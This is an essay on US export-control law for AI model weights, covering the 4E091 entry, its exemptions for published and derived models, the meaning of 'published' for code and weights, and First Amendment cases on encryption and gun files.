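Note 1 to entry 4E091 excluded weights that had been "published" as defined in section 734.7(a). The note was hardly necessary, because section 734.3(b)(3) already places published technology outside the EAR. BIS had amended part 734 in 1996 to make an exception to that rule for encryption software, but it did not do the same for weights.

The general rule gave developers a broader exemption than the note alone would have, because items that a note removes from an entry remain subject to the EAR. A developer that posted its weights publicly did not have to notify BIS. The exclusion also had no upper limit on training compute, so published models trained with 10²⁶ and 10²⁸ operations would both have qualified.

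Publishing the weights did not require a license, but sending them privately before publication could. For example, a developer that planned to release a model in June needed a license to send the weights privately to a partner in India in May.

### Closed models behind the best open model

Note 2 also exempted some closed models. 4E091 did not cover a closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model, using the most efficient published training methods. In effect, the threshold for closed models was 10²⁶ operations or the number needed to match that published model, whichever was higher.

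In January 2025, BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the matching number was probably below 10²⁶ and Note 2 had no effect yet. But a sufficiently capable open release would have raised the threshold for every closed developer. The open model did not have to be American, so a Chinese company could have freed an American competitor's closed model from the license requirement by publishing a better open model. A developer could also have raised the threshold by publishing a model of its own, so the exemption had some strategic value.

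BIS said it wanted to reduce the burden on closed developers. If anyone can download the best open model, nobody planning an attack has a reason to steal a weaker closed one. BIS had made a similar argument about encryption in 2011, that controlling what everyone can already get achieves nothing. Here it extended the argument from published items to unpublished ones that are no better.

The text of Note 2 did not quite fit this reasoning. BIS described the exempt models as "less powerful" than the most powerful open one, but the note compares training operations, not power. Suppose the most powerful open model was trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and a company with secret, highly efficient methods uses 1.5 × 10²⁶ to train a closed model that outperforms it. The closed model would have been exempt, even though it would have been a valuable target for theft. A less skilled company that used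 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a worse model would still have needed a license. The first case was plausible, since BIS itself wrote that closed developers' proprietary methods were giving them more capable models for the same amount of computation.

The matching number would also have been hard to calculate. Capability was to be judged by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", but BIS did not specify which tests to include or how to weight them. To give exporters some certainty, BIS did provide that the number should not fall as training methods improved. Otherwise, a model that a company could freely export in March might have needed a license in September because someone had published a more efficient training method.

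Companies could classify a model themselves only by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (a Commerce Department body that tested AI models) and the Department of Energy. If neither existed, they had to ask BIS to classify the model. A closed developer might therefore have waited some time after an open release before it could safely use the exemption.

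### Models derived from open ones

Many companies download an open-weight model and train it further on their own data, for instance to improve its translation. BIS therefore exempted the resulting models, even if the company kept the new weights private, as long as the additional training was limited. Note 1 set the limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the number of operations in Note 2, whichever was higher.

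The 25 percent is thus a share of the matching number, not of the operations used to train the open model the company started from, so adapting a smaller model does not reduce the allowance. If the matching number is 2 × 10²⁶, the allowance is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, whether the starting model took 10²⁶ operations to train or 10²⁵.

BIS gave the fixed part of the limit as 2 × 10²⁵ in its explanation of the rule, but the regulation itself says 2.5 × 10²⁵, and the regulation's figure applied. The larger figure also makes more sense, because it is exactly 25 percent of 10²⁶. The discrepancy could only have affected anyone while the matching number was below 10²⁶, since above that point the 25 percent limit is higher than either figure.

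A company that exceeded the allowance did not necessarily need a license, because the entry covered the derived model only if it also met the entry's ordinary conditions. The count of operations appears to have included both the original and the additional training. If a company added 5 × 10²⁵ operations to an open model trained with 10²⁵, the total was 6 × 10²⁵, which was below 10²⁶, so the entry did not cover the model.

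### Models trained on another model's output

A company can also build on a model without using its weights directly, by training a new model on text the original generates. BIS wrote a special counting rule for this practice, which also favored published weights.

If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to count the operations used to train that model.

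Suppose a company trains a closed model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and uses a fifth of them to train on unpublished text generated by a "teacher" model, which itself took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If the teacher's weights are closed, the count is at least 1.7 × 10²⁶, which puts the new model over the threshold. If the teacher's weights are published, the count is 8 × 10²⁵ plus the operations used to generate the text, which would usually keep the new model below the threshold. If the company also publishes the generated text, it does not have to add anything to the 8 × 10²⁵.

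Without this rule, a company could have used a controlled model to train a smaller one with much of the same ability, then exported the smaller model freely. This risk hardly arises when the larger model's weights are open, because anyone can already download them.

### A worked example

Five invented models show how the exclusions interact. A company plans to publish the weights of Alder, a model it trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Two other companies have closed models called Birch and Cedar, trained with 1.9 × 10²⁶ and 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations respectively. A partner with early access to Alder's weights has made two closed versions of it, Alder Law with 4 × 10²⁵ additional operations and Alder Code with 6 × 10²⁵.

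Each owner wants to send its weights to a company in India. Before Alder's release, the best open model is much weaker and the threshold is 10²⁶. The example assumes that BIS has confirmed a matching number of 2 × 10²⁶ after the release. The allowance for derived models is then 5 × 10²⁵.

| Model | Total training operations | Before Alder's release | After Alder's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (open) | 2 × 10²⁶ | License needed | Not subject to the EAR |
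| Birch (closed) | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | License needed | Not in 4E091, because it is below the matching number |
| Cedar (closed) | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | License needed | License needed |
| Alder Law (closed, derived) | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | License needed | Not in 4E091, because the additional training is within the allowance |
| Alder Code (closed, derived) | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | License needed | License needed |

The control covers Cedar but not Alder Law, even though Cedar took less training in total. This makes sense because anyone can get most of the training behind Alder Law by downloading Alder, while nobody outside Cedar's company can get any of Cedar's. Birch and Alder Law are still subject to the EAR, unlike Alder.

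The results depend heavily on the matching number. Suppose Alder's developer trained its model inefficiently, and the model could be matched with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations using published methods. Birch would still need a license. So would Alder Law, because the allowance would shrink to 3.75 × 10²⁵. If Alder's developer had instead used excellent secret methods, and matching the model with published methods took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, none of the four closed models would need a license under 4E091. Only Alder's exemption would be the same in every case, because it depends on publication alone.

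### Why BIS left out published weights

The Commerce Department had studied open weights before it wrote the rule. In an executive order of October 30, 2023, President Biden told the department to consult the public and report on powerful models whose weights are widely available. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department. Its request for comments, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), asked whether the order's cutoff of 10²⁶ operations would remain a useful measure of risk, what could be learned from the history of open source software, and whether anyone could regain control of weights once they had spread.

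In its report of July 30, 2024, NTIA (2024) considered three approaches: restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose the second and recommended that the government not restrict open weights "at this time". The recommendation applied to the models that existed then, and NTIA acknowledged that the report offered relatively little insight into future releases. It also listed restrictions on access among the steps the government might take if monitoring revealed serious risks.

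Six months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security reached a similar conclusion and cited the report. It said that leaving out open weights was consistent with its general practice, but it also gave reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because of the closed developers' proprietary methods. It also determined that "for now" the benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the risks.

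Most of the benefits BIS had in mind came from letting people outside the large AI companies work with the models. Small research groups could study safety and defenses against cyberattacks. Small businesses could build products that require expertise the leading developers lack, and BIS noted that such firms had used open-weight models to develop many of the best translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could examine the models' risks for themselves. With a closed model, only the developer, those who had negotiated access and anyone who had stolen the weights could use them.

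These reasons support a temporary exemption better than a permanent one. The benefits of open models would continue as the models improved, but the argument that they were less powerful would weaken if they caught up with the closed models BIS was worried about. BIS had justified its strict licensing policy by pointing out that one leak could give terrorists permanent access to an advanced model, and publication gives everyone that access. Exempting published models was therefore consistent with the licensing policy only while they were less dangerous than the controlled ones.

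BIS said it would keep monitoring the risks of open weights but wrote no limit into the exclusion. If a developer had published a much more powerful model, BIS could have changed the rule for later releases but could not have recalled the weights. The exclusion therefore relied on the government noticing a dangerous model before its release, or on developers deciding not to publish one.

### From non-enforcement to removal

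The AI Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave companies until May 15 to comply with most of it and until January 15, 2026 to meet the security guidelines for storing weights. On May 13, under a new administration, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, calling the policies behind it "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

The announcement did not repeal the rule. A year later, on May 12, 2026, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO also decided that a blanket promise not to enforce a rule is itself a rule, so Commerce should have submitted that promise to Congress.

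According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies with closed models above the threshold arguably could have relied on the announcement, but the government has five years to bring a case under the Export Control Reform Act. The firm advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule. In theory, a company that had sent covered weights to India without a license in June 2025 could have faced a penalty as late as June 2030. Companies that had published their weights did not face this risk because they had never needed a license.

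The formal rescission took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). BIS stated there that the AI Diffusion Rule had never been enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of an older rule on foreign-made chips. But BIS removed 4E091, so the rule on weights produced abroad, which covered only items in 4E091, no longer applies to anything.

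BIS did not replace 4E091 with another control on weights. The November 2026 rule covers the chips used to train and run models. Among other things, exporters now need a license to supply advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS also added license requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and tightened the rules for companies that manufacture and package chips. The rule may make it harder for Chinese companies to train powerful models, but it does not restrict what an American developer does with finished weights. It is an interim rule, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

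Closed weights in the United States are still subject to the EAR, like other technology there. The government can also still restrict particular models, as its June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed. Note 1 and Note 2 disappeared with the entry they belonged to, but published weights are still outside the EAR under the general rule for published technology.

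## What counts as published for source code and for weights

The exclusion for published software and technology depends on whether the public can get the material "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The regulations settle easy cases, such as a book sold in a shop. In harder cases, developers must rely on lawyers' opinions or on guidance from BIS, which mostly concerns scientific papers and conferences.

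The most useful guidance is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which rewrote the definition of "published". It explains that neither copyright nor ownership of the physical copy is a restriction that keeps a work from counting as published. A novel is therefore published even though its readers may not print and sell their own copies.

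### Source code

The clearest case of published source code is a public repository, a website where anyone can read and download a project's code. Section 734.7 includes publicly accessible websites in its definition of "published," and BIS gives free open source code online as a common example of publicly available encryption. The Linux Foundation interprets the definition the same way for its own projects. A private repository that only invited contributors can open does not qualify.

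When BIS proposed the current wording in 2015, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole" because a site might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for keeping material online. BIS kept the wording, so a page with few visitors can qualify. Neither the regulation nor the 2016 guidance addresses code that its author later takes down. The phrase "has been made available" suggests that such code remains published, and other people may still have copies.

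It is less clear whether software that people must pay for counts as published. The older version of *Sec. 734.7 Published information and software* in the Code of Federal Regulations limited prices to cost. The current text in eCFR has no such limit and includes paid subscriptions, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the new definition as having the same scope as the old one. In its frequently asked questions, BIS (2016) also still expected fees for conferences and factory tours to be reasonably related to their cost. The rules therefore cover a database that anyone can subscribe to, and BIS guidance covers free downloads, but neither clearly covers a program that costs $500 a copy.

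BIS counts a free smartphone app as publicly available once the developer has met the mass-market requirements. Most such apps are proprietary, and their terms usually forbid users to share copies. BIS apparently does not treat those terms as disqualifying "restrictions", presumably because anyone who wants the app can get it from the same place.

Source code posted under a license that forbids commercial use very likely still counts as published. Under BIS's guidance on copyright, a work can be published even if its author grants no license and can stop others from copying it, so a license that allows some copying should not make the work less published. For encryption source code, section 742.15(b) also expressly permits royalties on commercial products. Code that readers had to promise to keep secret would not count as published, because that promise restricts dissemination.

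Code that an author sends to journal reviewers can also count as published if the author intends to make it public once the journal accepts it. For such submissions, section 734.7 mentions algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge", but not source code. It probably includes source code, since BIS accepted in the same 2016 rule that the fundamental research exclusion should cover software. Commenters had argued that scientists may write their findings in "computer language".

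A company that sends unreleased code to a security firm in Germany to be checked for bugs is making an ordinary export, even if it plans to publish the code next month, because the firm is not a journal reviewer. Encryption code is harder to classify even when it goes to a journal, because it stops being subject to the EAR only when it is "publicly available", and a reviewer's copy is not available to the public in any ordinary sense.

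### License terms on open weights

Licenses for open weights often restrict more than commercial use. Soon after BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the law firm WilmerHale advised in *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) that 4E091 would exclude many open-weight models "depending on the terms of their license". Neither WilmerHale nor the rule specified which terms would matter.

Three models from 2025 show the range of terms:

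- The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a short open source license. Anyone may use, change, copy and sell the weights if they keep the copyright notice and the license text.
- Google's terms for Gemma 3 allow people to pass on the weights, but they must bind each recipient to Google's list of prohibited uses.
- Meta's license for Llama 4 also allows copying, but its policy on acceptable use forbids military applications, among others. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission. Meta grants no rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to people living in the European Union or companies based there.

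All three models took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so 4E091 would not have covered them whatever their license terms. If a model above that threshold had been released under the same terms, it would have mattered whether its weights counted as published.

R1 passes the test easily. A ban on certain uses, such as Meta's ban on military applications, probably doesn't disqualify weights, since it limits what people can do with them, not whom they can give them to. Google's terms set a condition on sharing the weights, but the GNU General Public License, which covers the core of the Linux operating system, also requires anyone who distributes copies to pass on its terms, and BIS wrote its 2000 exception partly for open source software.

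Meta's exclusion of Europeans is the hardest of these terms to reconcile with publication. The argument from copyright still helps, because a book remains published when its author refuses to license a French edition. However, it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since an automated process produces them. If it does not, Meta's terms are only a contract, and BIS has exempted copyright restrictions from the test but not contractual ones. On a plain reading of the rule, the case for treating such weights as published still seems stronger, since nearly anyone can obtain the file, but a company facing penalties might not want to rely on it.

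A strict reading would also be perverse, because a developer that prohibited military use could lose the exemption while one that allowed all uses would keep it. Such prohibitions may do little to limit access anyway. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the license. They conclude that technical access to weights matters more for governance than legal restrictions do.

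### Access forms and selected researchers

Meta asks people to give their details and accept the license before they download Llama 4 from its website. The regulations do not mention such forms. The University of Washington's *Publicly Available (EAR)* is strict, describing a qualifying website as one the public can use "with no access controls".

BIS has been more lenient in comparable cases. A library can control entry for physical security and still be open to the public. The organizers of an open conference can choose attendees by scientific competence, as long as all technically qualified people are eligible and attendees may take notes.

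By analogy, weights are probably published if anyone who fills in the form gets them, but probably not if the developer uses the form to turn away competitors or people of certain nationalities. In BIS's example of an open factory tour, even the company's competitors can attend. The form may also stop mattering if the license allows copying, because someone who has downloaded the weights can then post them on a site without a form.

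Giving weights only to selected researchers does not necessarily publish them. Section 734.7 covers material sent to "researchers conducting fundamental research" only if the sender intends it to become public once accepted for publication or presentation. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered a company that wants to share proprietary information with a university group that includes a Chinese scientist. The EAR do not apply if the university may freely publish the information, but if the parties have agreed not to publish it, the company must find out whether it needs a license.

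An AI company that lets ten universities test its weights under a confidentiality agreement has not published them, however many researchers take part. This follows from BIS's guidance, although BIS was not writing about weights. The company could not rely on the conference example either, because the researchers may not share what they receive.

### Leaked and stolen weights

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted them on an internet forum, where anyone could download them. BIS had no specific control on weights at the time, so the leak did not test how the definition of "published" applies.

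The definition does not specify who has to make the material available. A commenter noted before the 2016 rule that the text did not seem to address information "posted by someone other than the rightful owner". The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed, but replied only that other laws and regulations deal with such cases. It did not decide whether leaked material is still subject to the EAR.

On a literal reading, leaked weights are published as soon as the public can download them. BIS's guidance on conference papers gives this reading some support, because it shows that breaking an agreement does not always prevent publication. A researcher may export a paper even if releasing it violates an agreement with a government sponsor, though the sponsor can still enforce the agreement.

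The opposing argument is that the owner never lifted its restrictions, so the weights are not available "without restrictions". BIS is also stricter when researchers violate specific national security controls they have accepted, in which case the EAR apply to the export. But someone who finds the weights on a forum has made no promise to anyone, so the literal reading is more natural for later downloads.

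Stealing code or weights does not by itself publish them. A thief who copies weights from a server in California and sends them to one buyer in Moscow has exported unpublished technology. It is less clear whether posting the weights publicly would violate the EAR, because BIS's guidance also exempts technology that "is made public by the transaction in question". Read literally, the guidance might mean that the thief violates the EAR by selling the weights privately but not by posting them for everyone. Other laws could still punish both acts.

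Under 4E091, the leak of a stolen model could also have removed controls from companies that had nothing to do with the theft. If the leaked model counted as the most advanced published one, it could have raised the threshold for closed models, and companies could have made exempt versions of it within the limit on additional training.

### Weights without training code or data

Developers often call a model "open" when they have released only its weights. Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders cannot reproduce such a model from scratch without its training code and data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source software, has a stricter definition for AI than these developers use.

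If a developer releases a model's weights but keeps the code and data private, only the weights count as published for export purposes. Under Note 1 to 4E091, the only test was whether the developer had published the "parameters", and section 734.7 applies to each piece of software or technology separately. BIS treats research similarly, so if scientists withhold part of their results because of security concerns, only that part becomes subject to the EAR.

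The rule for encryption programs is stricter. Outside the mass-market route, a free compiled program remains subject to the EAR unless its source code is also public. If BIS had applied the same rule to AI, treating weights as the compiled program and the training code and data as its source, many open-weight models would not have qualified for the exemption.

### Why weights are neither source code nor object code

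That comparison does not really work. Anyone with an encryption library's source code can look for mistakes in it and, because compiling it into object code often takes only minutes, can also check that it matches the published program.

Model weights have no original text equivalent to source code. Training code shows how the developer adjusted the weights, but not what the finished model can do. The training data influences the model, but a person could read a great deal of it without learning whether the model can, for example, find flaws in software. Even someone with all the data would have to repeat the costly training to produce a similar model.

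Weights are as hard to read as object code, but people adapt a model by changing its weights. The GNU General Public License defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications, so weights arguably qualify under that definition. They fit BIS's definition much less well, because billions of numbers are hardly a "convenient expression" of a process.

Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders run the model, test it and study its internal workings, which is much more than they can do with a closed model. But they cannot check for a hidden flaw just by reading the weights, as they can with the source code of a short encryption program.

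The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was not entirely consistent about whether model weights are software or technology. In explaining the AI Diffusion Rule, it called AI models "software programs", but it listed their weights as technology. The general exclusion covers both published software and published technology, so open weights would have been exempt either way, though the choice mattered in other respects.

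Classing weights as technology rather than object code affected access by foreign employees, because the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If BIS had classed weights as object code, an Indian engineer in California could have worked with them without a license or a waiver. The technology label is awkward here too, because under the 2016 rule (Federal Register, 2016) an inspection counts as a release only if it actually reveals technology or source code. Looking at a few pages of weights reveals almost nothing, but copying the whole file gives the engineer the model.

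Calling weights technology also kept them from following the precedent of encryption software, which BIS controls for what it does. BIS could have made the same argument about weights, but it instead grouped them with blueprints and formulas, which normally stop being subject to the EAR once published. BIS did not give this as its reason for choosing the label.

### The two exemptions compared

The table compares the current rule for encryption source code with the rule for weights while 4E091 was on the control list.

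| | Encryption source code | Model weights under 4E091 |
|---|---|---|
| Object covered | Public source code in 5D002 and the matching object code | Published weights, however many operations the training took |
| Test of publication | The general test in section 734.7, plus notification where required | The general test in section 734.7 |
| Notification | Only for non-standard cryptography | None |
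| Fees | Royalties on products are allowed; the status of high prices for copies is unclear | No separate condition; the status of high prices for copies is unclear |
| Derived works | A closed product containing the code needs its own classification | 4E091 did not cover a closed model derived from published weights if the additional training stayed within the limit |
| Effect on other items | Foreign manufacturers need not count the code as controlled US content | A sufficiently advanced published model raised the threshold for unrelated closed models |

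The rules for source code and weights differ most in how they treat derived works. BIS could measure the additional training of an open model and set a limit on it, but it has no similar measure of how much a company has added to an encryption library.

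## Whether published code and weights have to be exempt

BIS created both exemptions by regulation and could narrow them the same way. Two arguments suggest that it has little choice but to keep them. One is that nobody can control a file once the public has copies. The other is that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the US government's power to stop people from publishing code. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relies on both. Neither argument settles what the government may do about an unreleased model.

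### Why recalling a file is impossible

Suppose 40,000 people have downloaded a file, many of them abroad. Each can easily copy it without the publisher knowing. BIS can order the publisher to take the file down, but it cannot find every copy or enforce an order against many of the people who have one. Requiring a license for further downloads would mainly burden people who obey US law, since anyone planning an attack could get the file elsewhere. BIS used much the same argument when it removed public object code from the EAR in 2011.

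This is a good argument about files that are already public. But before a first release, a single company may hold the only copies of a model's weights, and it can comply fully with an order not to publish them. The government has the most control before the release and loses nearly all of it soon afterward. Because released weights cannot be recalled, there is also a reason to examine a dangerous model before it is released.

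Under the general exemption, a developer needs no license to post a file for the first time, and nobody needs one to pass on a file that has been public for ten years. The fact that published files can't be recalled justifies only the second exemption.

A first release of weights also usually gives away more than a first release of encryption code. If the encryption method is already in a textbook, a foreign programmer could write the code without much trouble. A model's weights have to be produced by training, and few organizations have enough chips to train an advanced model. Stopping the release of weights can therefore deny people something they could not easily make themselves.

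### Whether others would publish anyway

A common reply is that stopping one developer achieves little if another soon publishes something equivalent. In *Model Panic*, the R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look for another source.

Some evidence supports this reply. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so a US ban on publication would not cover their developers. Hedlin also cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Foreign companies also advertise their independence from US rules. Lawfare, a site on national security law, reported that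 after the June 2026 directive to Anthropic, a Japanese lab released a model promoted as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

But a delay of several months can be valuable. The R Street Institute notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, could find hundreds of vulnerabilities in Firefox and decades-old flaws in other software. If open models gain this ability six months later, programmers have that time to fix the flaws. The same delay would probably help less against biological weapons, since new medical defenses usually take longer to develop than software patches.

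The reply also assumes that other developers will remain free to publish. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, July 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to rein in open-weight models, and that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions. If both governments restricted releases, each country's controls would make the other's more effective. But Chinese companies have a commercial reason to keep publishing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving the weights away and selling the products and services around them.

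The added danger of a release depends on what is already available and to whom. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* notes that China may already have powerful closed models, while smaller groups may rely more on open ones. The article opposes export controls on open models because requiring developers to check who their users are would destroy open access, and because intermediaries could get around the checks. It still proposes assessing each model under independent oversight and making the riskiest available only to vetted researchers.

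In 2025, BIS made a similar comparison for closed models in Note 2 to 4E091 but applied no such test to open ones. In its 2024 report, NTIA had advised the government to track the gap between open and closed models and compare indicators of risk with specified thresholds. That advice fits the argument about availability better than an unconditional exemption does.

### Three challenges to the encryption rules

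In the 1990s, three Americans argued in court that the export rules on encryption violated the First Amendment. This free-speech argument does not depend on whether a control works.

#### Karn

Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department in 1994 whether *Applied Cryptography*, a book with source code printed in it, could be exported. The department said the book was outside its controls but classed a disk containing the same code as a munition, and Karn sued over the disk.

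A federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled against Karn in 1996. It assumed that source code was speech but found that the government regulated the code for what it could do, not for the ideas in it, and accepted the national security justification. In January 1997 the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question, because the Commerce Department had just taken over encryption controls. The January 2000 rule then allowed people to post such code after giving notice, and no appeals court ever ruled on Karn's free-speech claim.

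#### Bernstein

Daniel Bernstein began his challenge as a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. According to the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), a ruling on gun files, the majority reasoned that cryptographers used source code to state hypotheses precisely, test them and review one another's work, and that the code was expressive when used in these ways. The majority did not decide whether object code was also expressive.

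The court found that the license requirement was a prior restraint, meaning people needed official permission before speaking. Courts are especially suspicious of such rules because officials can use them to suppress speech without proving that it is unlawful. The majority objected that licensing officials had too much discretion, that their decisions had no firm deadline, and that applicants could not get meaningful review in court. The dissenting judge saw encryption source code as a tool for building something, even if academics sometimes shared it to show what they had built.

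The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling less than five months later, in September 1999, so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the January 2000 rule made the rehearing moot. Bernstein later revived the suit, and a district judge dismissed it in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the remaining rules against him.

#### Junger

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. He lost in the district court, but in April 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

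The court sent the case back for a lower court to apply "intermediate scrutiny" to the export rules, rather than striking them down itself. Under this test, the government may restrict speech to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, if the restriction does not burden much more speech than necessary. No court seems to have later decided whether the rules passed.

*Junger* is therefore the only one of the three cases with a surviving appeals court ruling that source code is speech. People often cite *Bernstein* for this point, but its opinion is no longer binding. Treating code as speech also does not guarantee a right to publish it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that programmers communicate through both source code and object code, but it upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. The ban targeted the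 program's ability to instruct a computer, which the court did not regard as speech.

### How far the cases influenced the 2000 rules

*Karn* and *Junger* can have had little influence on the January 2000 rule. Karn had lost in the only court that considered his constitutional claim, and the ruling for Junger came almost three months after the rule.

*Bernstein* is more likely to have mattered. When the White House announced its new encryption policy on September 16, 1999, the Ninth Circuit had not yet withdrawn its ruling against the license requirement. Even after the court agreed to rehear the case, the government risked a broader and more lasting defeat. The new exemption removed that risk by giving Bernstein and people like him most of what they wanted.

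The litigation probably encouraged the new policy, but the change was already attractive to the government for commercial reasons. Most of the policy concerned commercial products, which software companies had lobbied for years to export more freely. The Bureau of Export Administration explained the source code provision by referring to open source development, and no binding judgment required the Bureau to go as far as it did.

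Bernstein's influence is easier to trace in the October rule, which adopted BIS's answer to his question about compiled programs.

### Files for 3D-printed guns

Both arguments can also be made for exempting computer files used to make guns. The files are easy to copy, and their publishers claim the same constitutional protection that Bernstein did, but BIS controls some of them even after publication.

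In January 2020, BIS took over export controls on many firearms from the State Department. Under the general exemption alone, anyone could have removed the files for making these guns from EAR control by posting them online. Section 734.7(c) prevents this for files that are ready to insert into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool, such as those in AMF or G-code format. It covers files for complete firearms and for frames and receivers, the parts that hold a gun's working mechanism.

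The paragraph is narrow and does not seem to cover a design that someone must first convert into a printer's format, or an essay about how a gun works. 3D Printing Industry's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security Imposes EAR Restrictions* reported that manufacturers could ask BIS, free of charge, whether a particular file counted as ready for insertion. BIS has thus shown that it can remove one subject from the general exemption without ending the exemption, and can limit the removal to files that can be used directly. It could draft a similar paragraph for weights.

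#### The federal dispute

The best-known publisher of gun files is Defense Distributed, a Texas company whose designs include the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. The State Department made it take files offline in 2013, and the company sued. After they settled in 2018, several states sued to keep the files under export control. The states won an injunction that kept the 2020 transfer of jurisdiction to the Commerce Department from applying to these files.

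The injunction ended when the Ninth Circuit ruled that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the State Department's decision to give up control of the files. According to the Federal Register (2021), publishers had to treat the files as munitions until May 26, 2021, when the ruling took effect and Commerce's rules replaced State's. The court decided only which agency's rules applied, not whether section 734.7(c) is compatible with the First Amendment.

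#### The New Jersey case

Since November 2018, New Jersey law has made it a crime to distribute to people in the state any code that can program a 3D printer to make a gun, unless they are registered or licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that all computer code is protected speech.

The Third Circuit rejected this argument on February 12, 2026. It agreed with the earlier courts that code can be speech, but held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code "with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". The judges reasoned that a musical score always expresses something, whereas code can make a machine perform a task that expresses nothing. The court also rejected the idea that code must be protected because people can learn from it, just as robbing a bank is not lawful because it teaches people how to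 rob banks.

Under the ruling, a publisher has to show that the law restricts an expressive use of the code. Courts should consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code;
- how people use it;
- who is communicating through it, and with whom or what;
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both;
- what it communicates, if anything.

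The company lost because its complaint lacked these facts. The complaint listed many file formats without explaining what the files contained or how anyone used them, and the company declined the district court's invitation to add details. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) suggested that the ruling could help technology companies, because it confirmed that code can qualify as speech if judges find it expressive enough.

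The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on April 10, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with additional signs of expressiveness. Edwards (2026) reported on September 25, in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, that the Supreme Court had ordered New Jersey to respond. If the Supreme Court takes the case and rules for Defense Distributed, governments will find it harder to defend controls on any kind of published code.

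#### What the controls have achieved

The gun controls have changed how Defense Distributed operates. Its website once let anyone download the files directly. According to the Third Circuit, the company now screens visitors, sends the files by encrypted transmission, and excludes both people outside the United States and New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms license. BIS required similar screening in 1996 for websites offering encryption software.

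3D Printing Industry found that designs for printed guns were still as common as ever on file-sharing sites. A control can therefore make an identifiable company more careful while doing little about copies already in circulation. This is what we would expect from the argument about recall, and it suggests that a similar rule for weights would be most effective if it applied before the first release.

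### Whether weights are speech

No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment covers model weights. When NTIA asked for comments, CDT (2024), a digital rights group, said the agency might have to tailor any policy on open models to satisfy the First Amendment. The free-market Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the amendment limits the government's ability to restrict the publication of these models.

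#### The case that they are expression

An article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity. If courts agreed, they would apply strict scrutiny, which is much harder for the government to satisfy than the test in *Junger*. The article acknowledges that the point is contestable and that the government could still regulate AI systems.

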